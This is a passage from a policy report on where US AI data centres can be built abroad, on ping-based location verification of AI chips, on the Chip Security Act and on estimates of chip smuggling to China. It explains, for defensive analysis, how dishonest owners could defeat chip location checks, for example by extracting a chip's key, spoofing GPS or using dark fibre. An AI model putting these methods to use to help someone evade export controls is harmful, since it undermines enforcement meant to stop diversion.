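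Dependence on a host country is easy to overlook when a deal is new. A data centre costs billions and cannot move, so a host that was eager for investment can later use the site as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, argue that a country with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could do real damage by credibly threatening to switch it off. They offer this as a reason for countries to host data centres, but it is equally a reason for the United States to be careful about where it builds them.

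The Brookings paper supports treating training sites more strictly than others, but it does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. It is the first in a series, funded by Google's charitable arm, and does not yet estimate how likely or damaging each risk is, so officials can't use it to rank host countries.

### The case for building abroad

The main commercial argument for a location is how soon a data centre can start running there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay cost a US site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, because the owner lost a year of income while demand was high. Doubling the price of electricity cost less, at $441 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference because most of the cost is chips and other computing equipment, which have similar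 prices everywhere.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. In their model, the UAE is 3.5% ahead of the United States in overall value. That is a small lead for a model built on public data and many assumptions, and the model leaves out the war with Iran. They also describe 100 megawatts as no longer large enough for frontier training, so their figures apply more to sites that serve customers.

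The argument for building abroad gets stronger if construction in the United States slows down, which is plausible. Grid connections are scarce, and Brookings reports that several states are considering bans on new data centres. With one more year of delay, the United States would fall to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada were in the AI Diffusion Rule's most trusted group, so a developer that needs to leave the United States can still build quickly in a closely allied country.

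There is also a diplomatic argument for building in the Gulf. CSIS argues that US data centres tie Gulf states to American technology, while a refusal could push them towards China, which regulates its chip exports less tightly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour working with the Gulf but want most overseas building to go to democracies, because Gulf governments have close ties to China and the region is volatile. The Gulf could not host all the overseas data centres anyway, since its countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

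These arguments are stronger for chips than for frontier weights. A country can host a large data centre, collect taxes from it and run models for its own hospitals and ministries without holding the weights of the newest closed model. Chips sold for those purposes still tie the host to American suppliers.

### Iranian strikes on data centres in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two were in the UAE and one was in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Brookings reports that AWS confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and that the fire suppression systems caused further water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Iran's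 military has also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, a data centre planned for OpenAI.

The strikes showed that a state would deliberately attack a commercial data centre in wartime. They also showed that an attacker can stop the chips working without destroying them, by cutting off the data centre's power or cooling. A backup site in a neighbouring country may not help much, because the drones reached two countries.

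Encryption keeps weights secret, but it does not protect the building that holds them from physical attack. If an attack destroys a site, a developer with another copy of the weights can restore them, but replacing the chips takes months or years. The backup site needs to be at least as secure as the first.

Encryption can still help after an attack, when staff and guards may leave and rescue workers or soldiers may enter restricted rooms. If the weights are encrypted on disk and the key broker is in another country, the developer can stop releasing keys until it knows who controls the building.

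Insurance prices are a rough measure of the danger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million after the fighting began. In their model, a short war with a six-month delay puts the UAE 1.7% behind the United States in value, and a long war puts it 7.8% behind, in sixth place. Those scenarios assume that insurance costs 0.5% or 1% of the capital invested each year, whereas the quoted price is 5% of the amount covered. If that price lasted and an operator insured the whole site, the UAE would do considerably worse than in the model.

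Hardening a site is possible but expensive. Brookings mentions underground buildings, drone jamming and air defences, but doubts they would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. A host government that promises not to inspect or seize the machines still cannot guarantee that a hostile neighbour won't attack them.

### Matching the site to the work

Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go where, and under what conditions. The answer depends mostly on four features of the project.

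**Training or serving.** Training can happen wherever there is enough power, since no customer is waiting for a reply. It also exposes the most, because researchers need broad access to the weights and the code that produced them, so it is the strongest candidate for a site at home or in a very close ally. Customers can be served through a narrow interface, and sites near them can respond faster. A site that runs models for a laboratory's own research should follow the rules for training, because it holds similar secrets. Fine-tuning also needs a limit, preferably set as both a fixed number of operations and a percentage.

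**Newest or older model.** Keeping a model's weights secret matters most while no openly available model is as good. The AI Diffusion Rule's moving threshold reflected this, and a developer can apply the same test by sending a model's weights abroad only once the best open model is as good. Until then, it can often serve customers abroad from data centres at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that the delay in sending a request to a distant data centre does not matter much for most current uses. This approach fails where privacy laws require local processing, and it may become less practical as uses that need fast responses, such as robots and live translation, spread.

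A government has the most power over companies based in its own territory, so it can reasonably give them easier terms abroad, as BIS did in its 2025 and 2026 rules. But a host government can still enter a building run by an American company and pressure any local staff who work there. A licence should therefore name the company that runs the machines day to day, the people who can reach the weights, and any parent company or large investor. It should also require a new approval if any of these change.

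**The host's legal powers.** A developer needs local legal advice on whether the host state can order an operator to hand over data, change its software or keep such an order secret. Host states can have similar concerns about foreign law. Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to a 2018 US law that lets American investigators demand data that US companies hold overseas, which the UAE saw as a threat to its sovereignty. One proposed remedy is a "digital embassy", which CSIS describes as a site where a foreign government or company keeps its data under its own law. An agreement to set one up could give an operator legal grounds to refuse an order, but the host would still control the police, the power supply and the roads. If a host could forcibly gain access to readable weights, the developer should send only models whose loss it could accept.

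## Checking that chips are where they are supposed to be

A licence that keeps chips in one country only works if someone notices when they leave. That is hard because the companies that design AI chips often don't sell them directly to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and that each sale is a chance to smuggle it. BIS looks for diversion using trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to foreign sites. Even so, it has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

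Officials can do part of this checking remotely. Ping-based location verification (PLV) measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, which gives a maximum distance between the chip and the sender.

### How PLV works

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
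3. The server records how long the reply took and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The conversion works because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in air, and about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

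If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away at fibre speed, or 750 km away at the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip cannot be there. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply faster than about 13 milliseconds rules out China more generally, even at the speed of light.

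Officials have to decide which signal speed to assume. Assuming fibre speed gives a smaller circle, but radio links carry signals at almost the speed of light, so a host that built a chain of them could make a chip look a third closer than it really is. A smuggler would be unlikely to do this, but a state might consider it.

Some systems try to be more precise by allowing for the delays of ordinary internet traffic, which takes indirect routes and waits in queues. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a host could beat such a system with dark fibre (cable that carries no other traffic), because its replies would arrive sooner than the system expects for that distance. Using the physical speed limit avoids this problem but gives a larger circle.

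### Borders close to the chip

PLV is much less useful near a border. If a chip answers a server in Hanoi in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 km, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 km from Hanoi, so the chip could be in northern Vietnam or in Nanning. The border is roughly 130 km from Hanoi. To show that the chip is on the Vietnamese side, the reply would have to arrive in under 1.3 milliseconds at fibre speed, or about 0.9 at the speed of light.

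The usual remedy is to put a server closer to the chip, ideally in the same city. This also leaves fewer opportunities for delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius at fibre speed. The time the chip spends signing the challenge also widens the circle. The server can't safely subtract it, because the host might have found a way to sign faster and could use the time saved to hide a longer distance.

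CSET puts the accuracy of PLV at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. PLV is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, or to tell a site in Singapore from one just across the water in the Malaysian state of Johor. A licence condition that chips stay out of China is therefore much easier to check with PLV than a condition that they stay in a particular building.

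### Slow replies and silent chips

A host cannot make a reply arrive faster than physics allows, but it can delay one, so a slow reply does not show whether the chip is near or far. If the server in Singapore gets its reply after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, since a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back by fibre. It could also be in the next street, behind a congested network or a host that adds a delay on purpose.

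PLV can therefore show that a chip is near a server in Singapore, but not that a chip is in China, so the burden of proof has to be on the owner. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that chip designers add location verification as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China. If a chip doesn't reply quickly enough, its owner has failed to prove this, which is a reason to investigate but not evidence of smuggling.

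The simplest way for a smuggler to avoid PLV is to disconnect the chip from the internet. To notice when a chip stops responding, officials also need a list of the chips that should respond. IAPS suggests a central registry that records each chip's identity, buyer and location.

Many chips will fail to report for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown, a repair or storage in a warehouse. Suppose a million exported chips must report, smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, and another 30,000 are silent for innocent reasons. If every smuggled chip is silent, one in four silent chips is smuggled, compared with one in 100 of all the chips. An inspector who investigates only silent chips will find smuggled ones 25 times as often as one who picks chips at random, but most visits will still be to honest owners.

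IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in response time. If a chip has responded to the same server in 2 milliseconds for months and then starts taking 9, somebody may have moved it, although a new network route could also cause the delay.

### Why PLV depends on the chip's key

The timing is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. An owner who has moved a chip to Shenzhen but claims it is in Singapore could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the server's messages. That computer cannot produce the chip's signature, so it has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen, a round trip that takes at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The reply then arrives too late to show that the chip is in Singapore, and the owner fails the check.

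The challenge has to be random for a similar reason. If the owner could predict it, the chip in Shenzhen could sign thousands of replies in advance, and the computer in Singapore could send them back immediately.

An owner who copies the private key out of the chip can defeat the scheme. The computer in Singapore can then sign each challenge without the chip, from the right distance, while the chip works in Shenzhen. The server might detect the same key answering from two places, but the owner can avoid this by keeping the chip in Shenzhen from answering.

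A location rule that uses PLV therefore depends, as encrypted weights do, on a key that the host cannot extract from hardware it physically holds. Officials also have to trust the servers. If the host government can tamper with a server on its territory, it can change the recorded times, so the verifying government should control the servers itself and compare results from several of them.

### CSET's comparison of location checks

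*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared PLV with the alternatives. It reviewed five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes PLV, satellite positioning (GPS), and methods that estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

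They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and PLV currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The right-hand column below gives one simple way a dishonest owner might defeat each method.

| Method | What happens | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
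| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Bring chips back before an announced visit |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Retrieve a diverted chip before the deadline |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Show different hardware or faked footage |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the chips on site | Alter the software's reports |
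| GPS | The chip works out its position from satellite signals | Broadcast false signals |
| Network-based location | The chip reports nearby networks or its internet address | Imitate those networks, or send traffic through another country |
| PLV | A trusted server times the chip's signed reply | Copy the chip's key |

The most precise ways to locate a chip are among the easiest to fool. According to IAPS, GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres in most cases, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods. But equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS signals, and real ones often don't reach the inside of a data centre. An export official usually needs to know only which country a chip is in, so it matters more that a method is hard to fool than that it is precise.

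CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of PLV and physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than PLV in any scenario.

A result this consistent doesn't depend on one particular guess about, say, the amount of smuggling, which is useful because nobody knows the true amount. But it still depends on any assumptions that all the scenarios share, and it doesn't show how much smuggling PLV would prevent. Feldgoise expects PLV to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter.

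CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria and supplement it with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Inspectors can also check machines that cannot respond to an outside server because they never connect to the internet, such as some of those at an SL5 site.

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a licence covers 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. If the inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the owner has no time to fetch chips from elsewhere. Having each chip sign a challenge on the spot is also safer than reading its label, since labels are easy to swap.

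### What PLV might cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, roughly the launch price of 29 H100 chips. The estimate is low because the chips probably need no new hardware, and the system is mainly software and a network of servers.

IAPS focused on the narrow task of showing that chips are not in restricted countries. It considered this feasible in the near future, but found several unsolved problems with locating any chip anywhere in the world. A government that wants a worldwide map of chips should expect to need many more servers. It should also budget separately for investigators, who will have to look into every chip that fails the check.

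### Checking a rented chip without the manufacturer's help

PLV needs a chip with a protected key, and a customer who rents a chip often has no access to such a key. In June, Alpay and Alpay tested an alternative that uses only ordinary software (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026). It lets the customer check whether the chip is the same one as before, whether it is the model the provider advertised, and roughly where it is.

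An AI chip contains many small processing units, and some are farther than others from a given part of its memory. Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that measures how long each unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. The resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint of the chip. It barely changed when they ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours, and it distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 every time.

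The pattern also reveals the type of chip. For example, Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and reading memory across the join takes about 15 billionths of a second longer. Alpay and Alpay saw this difference clearly on the B200, while an older V100 did not show it. A provider that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble hiding the swap.

To check location, they timed replies to computers in known places and used the same distance formula as PLV. The results depended heavily on how close those computers were:

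| Test | Nearest useful measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine said to be in Sofia, 30 measuring points | Within 3,168 km | Rejected 9 of 11 false locations, but not Reykjavik |
| V100, 167 measuring points | Within 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; rejected all 11 false locations |
| B200, 168 measuring points | Within 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; rejected all 11 false locations |

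For the B200, the nearest measuring point got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km limit. Alpay and Alpay discarded another measuring point because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position, which was probably wrong. A government running PLV would have to be sure where its own servers are.

These certificates are weaker than PLV against a dishonest provider. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a provider from using a second machine to answer in the chip's place. But in the B200 test, the timed replies came from the host computer's network connection, not the chip. A provider could in principle have a computer in the claimed city answer the timing test while a chip in another country runs the fingerprint program. A certificate that contains both results doesn't show that they came from the same building.

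The fingerprint is also not secret, so a provider with full control of the machine might record the pattern and send it back later. The fingerprint test compared two different chip products, so it provides little evidence that the method can tell two B200s apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that. They recommend signed attestation where the hardware offers it, and describe their method as useful mainly with cooperative hosts.

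Customers could still use this as a cheap way to catch a provider that has misdescribed its service. Export officials should treat it as supporting evidence.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

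The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Under that wording, chips already installed abroad would apparently not need one unless they changed hands or moved to another country.

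PLV is only one of the permitted mechanisms. The others include inspections and statements from companies, and any one mechanism is enough, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the bill as leaving the choice to companies, while Rehman reads the March text as giving it to the Commerce Department. Who chooses matters because a company's own statement is far weaker evidence than a signed and timed reply.

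Rehman, who has no legal background, criticizes the text because its "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare, and because its deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. The Commerce Department could fix both problems in the detailed rules by requiring surprise visits and setting shorter deadlines, since the text sets only upper limits. One year may be long enough. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks chosen partly because governments and companies could introduce them in about that time.

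Nvidia has objected to anything that would let an outsider disable its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, responds that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This stops the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a company from adding one.

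A chip that fails a location check under the Act would keep working, and enforcement would be left to investigators, who can go after the exporter or refuse further licences. IAPS had suggested that chips might shut down or slow down if they could not prove their location. This would punish the smuggler directly, but it would also shut down or slow down honest customers' chips during a network fault.

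The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other bills on chip exports to the NDAA, a plan Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, quoting Politico). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The final text was due within days and could still differ from the March version. If the Act becomes law this month with the same deadline, the requirement would have to be in place by December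 2027.

### Whether the chip industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

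Foster wants the bill to pass, so the account is not neutral evidence. Both statements may also be partly true. Nvidia may be able to add PLV to its newest chips, while other manufacturers or owners of older chips would find it harder.

The disagreement could affect how the law works. The March text requires reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. A company that wanted to avoid PLV could argue that it was not feasible on that day, and the Commerce Department might then have to accept a weaker mechanism.

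The public evidence suggests that the basic method is feasible. Alpay and Alpay located a B200 using public measuring points, which shows that the timing works with existing networks, and several of Nvidia's chips can already sign statements about themselves. But nobody has publicly shown PLV working on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have a reason to cheat.

Nvidia also has its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which helps customers monitor their chips across several data centres. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

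By 30 November 2026 Nvidia was presenting the software as an anti-smuggling tool. It said it would require its use by neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia will continue to check products at customers' sites. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised places.

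Voltgrid News points out several gaps. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. The signed statements that the software relies on are available only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the older H100. The requirement also doesn't apply to other kinds of buyer, such as a firm that uses the chips itself.

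Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the sales that the software is supposed to police. A licensing official should ask for the raw timing results, or have a government or independent body run the servers.

Sellers may accept the checks willingly if they lead to faster approvals. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were another hurdle for honest customers, but the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went.

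### What a chip's location leaves out

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque data centres. That is not a strong objection to PLV, which only needs the chip to answer a message. The article's other objection, that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it or for what, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

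PLV cannot show who is using a chip, so a government also needs customer records to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access. PLV can only help by confirming which data centre's records to ask for, and only if no other data centre is nearby.

PLV can warn a developer that someone may have moved a machine, so that the developer can stop sending keys to it, but it does not stop anyone from copying model weights.

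### Writing a location check into a licence

BIS can put location conditions in individual licences without waiting for the Chip Security Act. A useful condition would set a maximum time for a chip to reply to a named server, since "the chips must remain in the UAE" leaves unclear what the operator must prove. If a chip licensed for a site in Abu Dhabi replies within 1 millisecond to a server in that city, it must be within 150 km of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. That rules out mainland Iran, which is more than 200 km away, as well as China.

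The licence should also specify who controls the server, how often each chip must answer, and how many missed replies trigger an inspection. Daily checks are reasonable because the messages are tiny. The operator should have to report chips before taking them offline for repair, so that inspectors can focus on chips that stop replying without notice. For machines never connected to the internet, the licence should give inspectors the right to arrive unannounced and choose which chips to see.

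## Counting the chips and computing power that get past location rules

Smugglers have taken AI chips into China despite the US rules, and Chinese companies have rented other chips that stayed in approved countries. Nobody has a full count of either. The evidence on smuggling ranges from a plea deal covering fewer than 2,000 chips to statistical models with estimates that reach more than a million.

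### Where the figure of 450,000 chips comes from

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but in H100 equivalents, a measure of computing power. Zakaria's count of physical chips was 378,000.

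Chip counts and computing power differ because newer chips are faster. The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate have about as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the central figure, and most of it at the top of the range.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of diverted computing power. One starts with the amount alleged publicly, reduces it to allow for errors, and then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. That last step is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25% of diverted computing power is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 400,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1 million at 10%, and 125,000 at 80%. The 25% figure is based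 partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

The other calculation starts with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists have interviewed the brokers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high figures give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the width of the range shows that the interviews leave the total very uncertain.

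The two calculations gave fairly similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, but both rely on press reports that may describe some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate. The published estimates also depend on each other, since Zakaria built on an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its broker calculation. Officials can reasonably assume that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but should avoid any policy that only makes sense if the number was as low as 250,000 or as high as a million.

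The rules have still had some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that the chips are harder to get in China than elsewhere.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The individual cases in Epoch AI's database of alleged diversion add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power, so the total depends heavily on whether those two are accurate.

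The larger case is the US prosecution of several employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent machines on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 Nvidia chips. However, in the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, or about 16,000 chips at the same average price. They also allege that most of the other servers went there, since the front company could not have stored or used so many. This inference is sensible but weaker than evidence of delivery.

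The best-supported case in the database, which involves a company called Hao Global, is much smaller. A plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Most of the other allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total, but this is true only if the allegations are accurate and the chips arrived. Epoch AI therefore treats the sum of the allegations as neither a minimum nor a maximum, although it is almost certain that the true total is higher.

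### Missing chips and mismatched trade records

The second large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or with a buyer somewhere else. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

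National trade statistics are even harder to interpret. Suppose China records far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China. Smuggling could plausibly explain the gap, because a seller in Malaysia has a reason to hide the destination, while a buyer in China has less reason to hide the purchase.

But trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Differences in product codes, shipping costs and the treatment of free-trade zones can widen the gap. The totals can also include ordinary servers that no export rule restricts.

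A surge in shipments is similarly ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion a year later. The technology news site Tom's Hardware said the rise could reflect new data centres in Malaysia or more smuggling through the country. Some buyers were also stocking up ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had not yet dropped.

Records of single shipments are better evidence. For the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used them to identify three ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

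- **Direct purchases.** Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials.
- **Shipments through other countries.** Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
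- **Hidden ownership.** Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has owners who may have ties to China.

The purchases and shipments come to about $15 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case. Kondi thinks the findings are almost certainly an undercount, because they include only chips named in the available documents. The findings show that these routes exist, but they can't confirm a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips.

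Megaspeed's ownership could make the chip sales to it illegal, though it is not evidence that the chips left Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. That requirement dates from November 2023. If Megaspeed had such a parent, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that stayed in Malaysia.

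### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). An admission against the company's interest is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it does not help estimate how many chips were smuggled.

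Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire describes the answers as evasive. The senators also asked about Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia could still have missed warning signs, and McGuire lists several. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, reportedly four days after a change of ownership and three weeks after the US tightened its rules. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a commitment from the Chinese technology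 company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. US rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. A chip designer's blacklist therefore has limited use unless the companies that resell its chips also apply it.

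### Renting chips in another country

Until the November 2026 rule on remote access, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in a third country if it was not under sanctions and the work was not for a prohibited purpose. Epoch AI's smuggling totals leave out rented chips, so they understate how much American computing power Chinese companies can use.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to train AI models in Malaysian data centres and take the results home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that four workers each carried 15 drives of 80 terabytes, and that they used rented servers. The total of 4,800 terabytes would take more than 14 months to send at one gigabit per second. The engineers could take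 the finished model home much more easily, since a file the size of Kimi K3 would fit on one drive.

Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. Even if every detail is right, the report describes one project and does not show how common such arrangements are. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott's opening statement gave no figures.

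Rented computing power should be easier to count than smuggled chips, because cloud companies measure it to bill for it. Tang and Tran (2026) make this point in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, but they add that some users linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries. A provider may then record the hours accurately but under a misleading name.

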